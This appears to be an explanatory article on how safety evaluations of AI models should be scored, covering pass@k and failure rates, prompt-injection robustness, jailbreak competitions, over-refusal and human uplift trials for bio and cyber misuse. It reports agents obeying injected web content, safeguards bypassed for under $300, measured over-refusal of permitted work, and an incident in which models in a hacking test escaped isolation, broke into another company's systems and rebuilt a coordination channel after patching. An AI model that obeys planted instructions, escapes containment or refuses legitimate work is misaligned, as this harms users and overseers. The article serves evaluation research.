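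A safeguard can appear to help on one measure and hurt on the other. When Anthropic added software that checks incoming text for injected instructions, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 in coding fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11 of 40. The rise is probably due to chance. Stronger protection had a clear effect in web browsing, where Anthropic also used a classifier to block dangerous actions. The number of scenarios broken fell from 71 of 129 to none for Mythos 5, and from 11 to none for Opus 5.

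Anthropic calls the assumptions behind these tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. By this argument, a k of 200 is too large for most real attackers.

But Anthropic also points out that one malicious web page or shared document can attack every agent that reads it. The attacker makes one attempt, and users supply the other k − 1 by sending their agents to the page. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.2% obey, the attacker controls 20 of them without retrying. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, so a particular page might fool no agents or a great many. Still, counting only the attacker's own attempts would badly underestimate the exposure.

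### Who publishes results by number of attempts

In early 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that one developer, Anthropic, was publishing such numbers. For Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that the previous model's rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for 100. In June, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic separated its results by setting and other developers did not.

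Gray Swan's benchmark has since allowed comparisons of several developers' models at the same number of attempts. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model to date on that benchmark.

Some results are still reported as a single percentage. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays two of OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol: 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in outside content. If the second figure means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 35% of the time. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the true rate over 15 attempts would be lower, but a single percentage isn't enough to work out how much lower.

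Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, also bases its main safeguard scores on single attempts. Each score is the estimated chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. The tracker covers 54 models on these tests, and the scores for three of the newest are below.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
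| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A one-attempt score is a fair way to rank models but an odd choice for this threat, because a person seeking a chemical weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 13% at Astra's chemical rate and 44% at Neon's. Both numbers are probably too high, for the reason already seen with prompt injections, but they are closer to what a security team needs to know.

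Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models, and the results show that the attacker's skill matters as well as the number of attempts. In one set of totals covering 26 models, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so if everyone had tried equally often with a 2.8% chance each time, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some people surely tried only a few times, but a per-attempt rate averaged over a crowd is still likely to understate what the best attackers can do.

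FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measures monetary cost, so it doesn't have to choose k. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards reliably and obtain help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Of four models tested under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had their safeguards bypassed for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Cost is easier to compare with a real attacker's resources than a number of attempts, and requiring reliability excludes a single fluke. The measure leaves out the risk of getting caught, which may deter an attacker more than $300 would.

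### A second measure for harmless requests

A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would have a perfect refusal score at any k, against any attacker. Refusal scores therefore need to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

Anthropic reports results for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received every request ten times.

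| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 8.45% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 0.36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5 | 89.0% | 0.18% |

Sonnet 5 is the safest of the four models by the first column, and Opus 5 is the least safe. But Sonnet 5 failed to help with about one permitted request in 12, compared with about one in 550 for Opus 5. The three extra points of refusal are worth that loss only if they prevent enough harm, which neither column measures. Refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones don't always conflict. On 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections, Opus 5 gave no harmful responses and refused 0.17% of the harmless requests.

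Control over the attempts also matters for harmless requests. A programmer who gets an unjustified refusal can rephrase the question and may lose only a minute. An agent working overnight may have nobody there to rephrase a refused request. If each of its 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the agent has a 22% chance of being interrupted at least once before it finishes.

Averages can hide who is affected. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable 5's safeguards detect certain topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows a fallback rate of 100% on the programming benchmark ProgramBench,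 so Fable 5 was in effect unavailable to those testers.

Anthropic offers the same model with some of these safeguards as Fable and without them as Mythos, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about version 5.1, puts the gap at 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps this arrangement for the newest versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore sets the strictness of its safeguards partly by who makes the attempts, and a refusal rate measured on Fable won't describe what an approved Mythos user can obtain.

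## The case for reporting failure rates instead of all-or-nothing scores

Choosing a score by who makes the attempts requires a value for k, which evaluators often don't have. A third approach, which doesn't require k, is to publish the per-run failure rate with an estimate of its uncertainty. Readers can then work out what the rate means for their own amount of use. A clinic that will run an agent 500 times a year and a bank that will run it 50 million times can both use that rate, whereas a pass^8 score covers only eight runs.

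### How k can decide the result

As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% if a run has any chance of succeeding, and pass^k approaches zero if a run has any chance of failing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model with no special training reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 tries on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers between them. With so few possible answers, guessing could explain much of that result.

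The same thing happens with safety scores. The table shows the chance of no failure in k independent runs for three failure rates.

| Failure rate | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | Expected failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1 |

On an all-or-nothing score, all three models look fairly safe at k = 10, and the first two look equally unsafe at k = 10,000, although one fails ten times as often as the other. Their failure rates and expected numbers of failures differ tenfold at any k.

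Brooker makes this complaint about pass@k, arguing that some value of k, usually a fairly low one, can make anything look good. Users don't judge an agent by its best try. Someone who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the agent is "a piece of junk", and someone whose job has several steps is happy only if every step works. Brooker accepts pass@k when tasks are simple, the checker is reliable and no human is waiting, because the chance of success then rises much faster than the cost of retrying. In other cases, Brooker thinks evaluators should use it rarely and justify it each time.

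This only partly supports reporting failure rates, because Brooker prefers pass^k for work with several steps, and pass^k also depends on k. But k is then the number of steps in the job, which is less arbitrary than a number an evaluator picks for a leaderboard.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes replacing pass@k with an estimated success probability and a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value given the data and a starting assumption. The same method works for failures. If the evaluator starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the estimated failure rate after c failures in n runs of one scenario is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Two failures in 100 runs give an estimate of 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 7%. Someone planning 1,000 runs should therefore expect about 6 to 70 failures, a range that shows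 the test was too small to help much with planning.

Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings by estimated probability settled sooner than rankings by pass@k. On two sets of contest problems, their ranking of 11 models settled after an average of about 27 and 44 runs per problem, compared with 49 and 70 for pass@k. But they counted a ranking as settled when it matched the ranking by average success over all 80 runs, which favours averages from the start. The comparison shows that pass@k is a poor way to estimate an average, but it doesn't show whether readers need the average.

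### From a rate to a number of incidents

The conversion is one multiplication:

expected failures = failure rate × number of runs

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over 10 million runs gives 100 expected failures. If the runs are independent, the actual number will usually fall between 80 and 120. If one fault can affect many runs at once, failures come in sudden clusters between long quiet periods and the total is harder to predict, but the expected number is still 100. The calculation does require the tested runs to resemble the real ones.

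Reporting failure rates makes small differences between models visible. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on thousands of variations of the same school mathematics problems, taking the majority vote of repeated answers. On one problem, two models that were both over 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, or about 254 and 614 mistakes per million such questions.

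Measuring rates this low takes many runs. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs, as many as the deployment in the example above. They reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by testing mostly inputs that tended to cause failures and then correcting for the imbalance. This worked because they could systematically vary the names and numbers in each problem, which is harder to do with requests for help with a crime.

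### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, applied the idea to safety. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), is named after the engineering practice of putting hardware under heavy stress to expose hidden faults. APST sends a model the same prompt many times and estimates the failure rate as the number of failures divided by the number of responses. It treats each response as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failing, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

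Broadwater compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organized by the kinds of risk that regulations and company policies cover. The main results use about 90 of these prompts, in 18 categories such as fraud and weapons. A shallow test, meant to imitate ordinary benchmarks, took three responses per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test took 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model labelled every response.

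The table compares the two models with the most detailed results. All rows except the first come from the 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0.

| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score in the shallow test (maximum 1) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful responses | 5.36% | 1.26% |
| Responses without a clear refusal | 14.14% | 0.46% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 6.10% |
| All failures | 19.50% | 7.82% |
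| Expected failures per 100,000 such prompts | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Broadwater reports that the models ranked differently in the shallow and deep tests, and that failure rates differed by up to a factor of two among models with similar benchmark scores. Of these two models, GPT-OSS was ahead in both tests, but its lead grew from about one point in the shallow test to nearly 12 in the deep test.

Extra depth can't explain most of that change. Three responses per prompt give a noisier estimate than 100, but not a systematically lower one. Based on the labels in the table, Gemma should have scored about 0.88 under the shallow test's rule of half marks for a missing refusal. Chance is very unlikely to explain its actual score of 0.978 over 270 responses. Something else about the scoring or the responses must have differed between the two tests.

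Deep testing identifies which prompts fail occasionally, since three responses per prompt will usually miss a rare failure. That is a good reason to run the deep test, even though the average failure rate may be about the same.

#### What counts as a failure

APST counts every response as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, so harmful answers and gibberish both fail. A response would also fail if the judge garbled its label, but this never happened in 72,620 judgements. Responses to harmful requests must also include an explicit refusal, so a model fails if it steers the conversation towards something harmless without saying no.

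Anyone who reads the total as a measure of danger will therefore be misled. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were nonsense that could not have helped a criminal. Gemma failed about 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS on the full definition, 4.2 times as often if only harmful responses count, and 11.4 times as often if missing refusals count too. (The published discussion also gives other ratios, including 1.16 for all failures, but these don't match the label counts.)

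Changes in temperature can also make the failure rate misleading. GPT-OSS's failure rate was 5.4 percentage points lower at temperature 0.8 than at 0. Harmful responses and missing refusals together accounted for only 1.7 points at temperature 0, so at least 3.7 points of the improvement must have come from less gibberish. The failure rate alone would make this gain in coherence look like a gain in safety. The other three models showed no clear effect of temperature.

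#### How far the rates carry

The incident counts apply only to the kind of request tested. AIR-BENCH prompts ask for things a model should refuse, so Gemma's 5.36% failure rate implies about 5,360 harmful responses per 100,000 such requests. If only one in 1,000 of a product's requests is like these, the figure drops to about five per 100,000 requests overall.

The uncertainty is larger than the number of responses suggests, because repeating a prompt gives a better measurement of that prompt but no information about untested ones. Gemma produced 9,000 responses at temperature 0, from only 90 prompts. If each response had come from a different, independently chosen prompt, the margin of error on 19.5% would be less than one percentage point. Accounting for the small number of prompts raises the margin to as much as seven points. Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation with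 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

### When one failure is too many

The expected number of incidents is a good guide when failures do similar, repairable damage that adds up. Suppose each of the 100 failures expected in 10 million runs is a wrong refund that costs $50 to correct. The total is $5,000, so a $50,000 safeguard isn't worth buying just to prevent these errors, and a model with half the failure rate is worth $2,500 more. The company can also use the expected count to plan how many complaints its staff should be ready for. Nobody expects zero wrong refunds, and it matters little whether there are 90 or 110 in a month.

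If the failure is a working recipe for a biological weapon, a company can't accept even one. It needs to know the chance of at least one failure over the whole period, which is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the failure rate and N is the number of runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 10 million runs would produce about 100 failures on average, and at least one is practically certain. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in a billion, which is far too low for anyone to confirm by running the model and counting failures.

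This calculation is the every-time score with k set to the actual amount of use. A published rate still helps because the company can put in its own N, but the company then bases its decision on an all-or-nothing number. The distinction hardly matters when the expected number of failures is far below one, because 0.01 expected failures means about a 1% chance of any. Neither number accounts for how bad a failure is, so a rate that mixes wrong refunds with instructions for making weapons is of little use for either decision.

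### What an average rate hides

The main objection to this approach is that a single rate averages over scenarios, while an attacker can target the worst one. Suppose two agents each leak data in 0.1% of runs, averaged over 1,000 scenarios. The first leaks 0.1% of the time in every scenario, while the second always leaks in one scenario and never in the other 999. An attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to get a leak from the first agent, but only one try with the second after finding the bad scenario.

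Putting the average into the formulas for repeated trials doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as two views of one underlying reliability, but shows that when the success probability varies, the true pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. For safety, the average can therefore exaggerate the chance of seeing any failure. If someone picks one of the 1,000 scenarios at random and runs it 100 times, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5% for the first agent and 0.1% for the second. The formula gives 9.5% for both, which overstates the second agent's risk of a leak to a random user and badly understates the risk of a leak to an attacker who knows which scenario to use.

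A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across all five business areas, its chance of solving a task at least once in 20 tries did not change significantly. They conclude that the average, pass@k and pass^k measure different things and that evaluators should report all three.

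A stronger form of the proposal would publish a separate rate for every scenario. Readers could then average the rates, find the worst one, or calculate either repeated-trial score at any k. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that, for a single question, error bars for "at least once in k" are easy to derive from an estimated probability. Error bars for a whole benchmark also require a model of how the probabilities vary between questions.

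Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) built such a model in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They took five runs per task from an existing collection of 80, fitted a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks, and estimated repeated-trial scores for up to 60 runs. On 3,600 science questions, the estimates differed from the scores based on all 80 runs by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when each question's observed rate was put directly into the formulas. On a contest with only 30 problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. These were all reasoning tests, where success and failure are both common. A safety test in which most scenarios show no failures provides much less information for fitting the curve, and the few scenarios that matter most to an attacker may not be in the test.

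## Whether one success in many tries helps a misuser

Pass@k suited Codex because unit tests could identify a working program among 100 samples. A misuser may have no such test. If nine out of ten answers are wrong and the misuser can't tell which one is right, the right answer is of little use.

A high pass@k means a misuser has a real chance of success only if four conditions hold. The misuser must have an easy and reliable way to check results, and enough time and money for k tries. A failed try must not hurt the misuser, for example by injuring them or using up something irreplaceable. The misuser must also succeed before anyone catches them or closes their account. Tests usually meet all these conditions, because an automatic grader checks each run, the developer pays, and the next run starts from a clean copy.

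### A five-step task

Suppose a harmful task has five steps, the model gets each step right 40% of the time, and the task fails if any step is wrong. With one try at each step, the misuser completes the task with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. How much ten tries help depends on when the misuser can check the model's results.

| How the misuser works | Chance of getting all five steps right |
|---|---|
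| One try at each step | 1% |
| Ten tries at each step, no check | 1% |
| Ten tries at each step, with a check that passes half of the wrong results | 6% |
| Ten tries at the whole task, checked only at the end | 10% |
| Ten tries at each step, with a check that passes a tenth of the wrong results | 49% |
| Ten tries at each step, with a perfect check | 97% |

The 97% is (1 − 0.6^10)^5, and the 10% is 1 − (1 − 0.4^5)^10. With a perfect check after each step, the misuser repeats only the steps that failed, which takes about 12 single-step tries on average. If the misuser could check only at the end, reaching 97% would take about 340 tries at the whole task. Without any check, the misuser has no reason to prefer any of the ten results for each step, so the nine extra tries don't help.

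The rows with imperfect checks assume that the misuser accepts the first result that passes and that correct results always pass. If the check passes a fraction f of wrong results, an accepted result is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance that a single try is right. With p at 40% and f at 10%, this is 87%, and five accepted results in a row are all right only about half the time. A check that catches half of all errors sounds useful, but it leaves the misuser with a 6% chance.

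A misuser who can't check answers any other way can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works if the model's wrong answers differ, but not if it keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to produce the same biological design no matter how testers prompted it, so agreement between runs may be weak evidence that an answer is right.

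### What a failed try costs

Time and money limit k. One person can make hundreds of hour-long tries in a year, but only about 26 two-week tries if they run one after another.

A single failed try can end the whole effort if it causes harm or is detected. The formula for imperfect checks has the same form as the earlier one for an attacker who risks a ban, so an arrest lowers the chance of success as much as an unnoticed mistake does. If one failed try in ten leads to an arrest, a misuser with a perfect check and unlimited tries has about a 50% chance of completing the five steps. Without that risk, success would be nearly certain.

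A refusal sets a misuser back less than any other kind of failure, because the misuser recognises it at once and can ask again. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because the user wastes effort on something that won't work. The arithmetic supports this suggestion, but a developer that tried it would also mislead any legitimate researcher whose question looked suspicious.

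Detection reduces the number of tries only if someone acts on it effectively. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, discusses an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to one timeline CSIS relays, OpenAI had noticed unauthorized activity by models in training weeks earlier, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate. No human misuser was involved, but detection had not stopped the models from trying again.

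### Checking software and checking biology

Someone who writes an exploit can often run it on a copy of the target program and see immediately whether it works. An AI agent can run the same test without help and keep trying until it succeeds. CSIS attributes AI's rapid progress in hacking partly to how easily results can be checked, since developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. The test is less reliable when the target is a live system, which may differ from the copy.

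A laboratory procedure can look complete on paper and still fail. OpenAI contrasts biology with mathematics, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. A novice has to either trust the answer or spend days or weeks in the lab finding out whether the procedure works.

Novices are not good at judging which answers to trust. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83.1% of the participants who used models tried to verify the models' answers. Yet when these participants said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. If five steps each depended on such an answer, all five answers would be right about 2% of the time, barely better than with no check.

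In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while users who didn't know how carried the errors forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic reports that several experts who tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this impression might arise partly because errors are harder to spot outside one's own field.

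A low success rate can still be useful to biologists with a laboratory. CSIS describes a project in which researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and obtained 16 that worked. That success rate of about 5% was enough because the team could test each candidate it made. The project also needed specially trained models, computer filtering and extensive laboratory screening. A pass@k score for biological design is therefore a better indicator of what such a team could do than of what a novice could do.

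### Trials with and without a model

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model, giving others only the internet, and comparing how they do. The comparison group matters because some people would succeed without the model. Suppose that in the five-step task a person has a 30% chance of success per step without the model and 40% with it. With no checks, the model raises the chance of completing the task about fourfold, from 0.24% to 1%. With ten tries per step and a perfect check, it raises the chance from 87% to 97%. Reporting only the pass@k of 97% would overstate the model's contribution, since the person would probably have succeeded without it.

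Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so the result is close to a pass@k for a person and a model together, and it includes the person's ability to check and learn.

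Zhang and colleagues ran their study entirely on screen, giving 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific training answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did a single coding task, either with or without models.

| Study | Outcome | Without a model | With a model |
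|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy over all problems, after statistical adjustment | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose between three and four times. They summarize this as 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a long virology problem for which the researchers supplied the key paper, people with models did no better, scoring 53.4% against 58.2% for people without them, perhaps because much of a model's value lies in finding the right information.

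In the laboratory, four people with models and five without completed all the core tasks, which is too few to be strong evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated a 1.42-fold improvement with models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore provides good evidence against a very large effect but little against a modest one.

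On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, participants with models were more likely to succeed than those without. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for that task, and their users requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants could send in samples and get sequencing results within 24 hours, but if the results showed that an attempt had failed, they still had to work out why. A novice who repeats the same mistake isn't making independent tries, so the pass@k formula will overstate the benefit of more tries.

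Anthropic's own trials have been smaller. In one 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Deloitte consultants graded the plans using a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

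A model may improve a plan without making it good enough to succeed. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a full procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's procedures were also significantly better than those of a group with only the internet. But even the best of the 12 contained two critical errors, so the group scored zero by the at-least-once standard, although the model clearly helped by the average number of errors.

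#### Trials of hacking

RAND, a research organization, ran a randomized trial of hacking for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

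These results show that an easy check isn't enough. Software gives quick feedback, but the participants still had to understand it, ask the next question and carry out the answer. Refusals slowed some of them down. Half of those with models met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, by contrast, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

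In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, while participants in the trial had up to eight hours.

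The follow-up had no control group, and both the models and the way of using them had changed, so it can't show how much each contributed. But an agent that runs its own commands and reads the results can check whether a try worked much more easily than a novice copying suggestions from a chatbot. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had made on the same target. Pass@k is calculated as if each try starts from scratch, so it understates the danger when a failed attack leaves a foothold for later tries.

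The simulated systems had no defenders, so failed tries carried no risk. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

### How well benchmarks predicted the trials

Benchmarks predicted the on-screen results better than the laboratory results. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average of 22.2%. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, however, access to o3 and similar models did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

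Even on computer-based tests, novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices sometimes rejected the models' answers or failed to ask for answers the models could have given. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of those questions online, so this result deserves less weight.

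Experts also expected more from the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
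| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate, but the groups were small, so the differences between them may be due to chance. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

A benchmark's criteria for success can also be wrong. In Anthropic's automated test of DNA design, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten targets, and only once. The company says the automatic grading may pass designs that wouldn't function and reject approaches that might. Any such false pass would inflate pass@k.

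The laboratory result covers models from mid-2025, which are now old for this field. In 2026, Anthropic said its capability assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant biological uplift. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of risk. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay on the laboratory trial, notes that long studies don't fit companies' release schedules and proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. According to the essay, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

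### When pass@k is too high or too low

For a novice attempting laboratory work, pass@k will usually overstate uplift. The novice can't reliably recognise the right answer, each try takes a long time, and further tries may repeat the same error. Even the average success rate may overstate it if it comes from a model working alone, because people don't draw out everything a model can do.

When someone attacks a private copy of the software, pass@k at the small k that testers use is more likely to understate how much the model helps. An evaluator who scores only complete attacks will also miss the advantage of checking each step, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 97% in the five-step example. Evaluators can reduce this error by recording how often the model succeeds at each step when given a correct result from the previous step.

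It is harder to say whether one success in many tries helps trained biologists with a laboratory. They can check results, but doing so takes time and money, and they could do much of the work without a model. The trial of written procedures suggests that models improve such people's plans, but it didn't test whether anyone could carry them out. According to GovAI's essay, trials for many of the most serious threats will probably be substantially harder to design. The essay recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now.

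Evaluators can sometimes tell which way pass@k errs without running a full trial. They could give people of the relevant skill level a mix of correct and incorrect model outputs and ask which ones they would act on. That would estimate f, the share of wrong results that get through, in hours instead of weeks. If people accept nearly every wrong answer, the average success rate is a better guide than pass@k. If they reject nearly all of them, evaluators still need to know how many tries a misuser could make. For attacks on live networks, evaluators could run an exercise with active defenders to measure the missing number, which is how often a failed try alerts someone.

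## Whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated

Trying again is worthwhile only if the outcome has a real chance of being different. That chance depends on how a model's failures are distributed among scenarios, which an average failure rate does not measure.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose two agents each fail in 1% of runs. The even agent has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario. The uneven agent fails half the time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the other 49. An evaluator with 100 runs could repeat one scenario or use a new one each time.

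| How the evaluator spends 100 runs | Even agent fails at least once | Uneven agent fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen scenario, repeated 100 times | 63% | 2% |
| A new randomly chosen scenario for every run | 63% | 63% |

When the evaluator repeats one scenario, the uneven agent has a 2% chance of getting a bad scenario, in which case it fails about 50 times. Otherwise it never fails. When every run uses a new scenario, each run has a 2% chance of meeting a bad scenario and then a 50% chance of failing, so the agent fails 1% of the time, the same as the even agent. The expected number of failures is one in all four cases, but the failures are clustered only when the uneven agent repeats a single scenario.

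Which agent is safer depends on how it is used. Someone who gives the uneven agent the same job every day has a 98% chance of never seeing it fail. With the even agent, the chance of going 100 days without a failure is 37%. But an attacker would also prefer the uneven agent, as with the two data-leaking agents earlier.

### Why the average rate gives too high an answer

Let p be the failure rate in one scenario and μ (mu) the average of p over all scenarios. Putting μ into the at-least-once formula, instead of scoring each scenario and then averaging, gives an answer that is never too low, and is too high whenever k is at least 2 and the rates differ:

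average of [1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k

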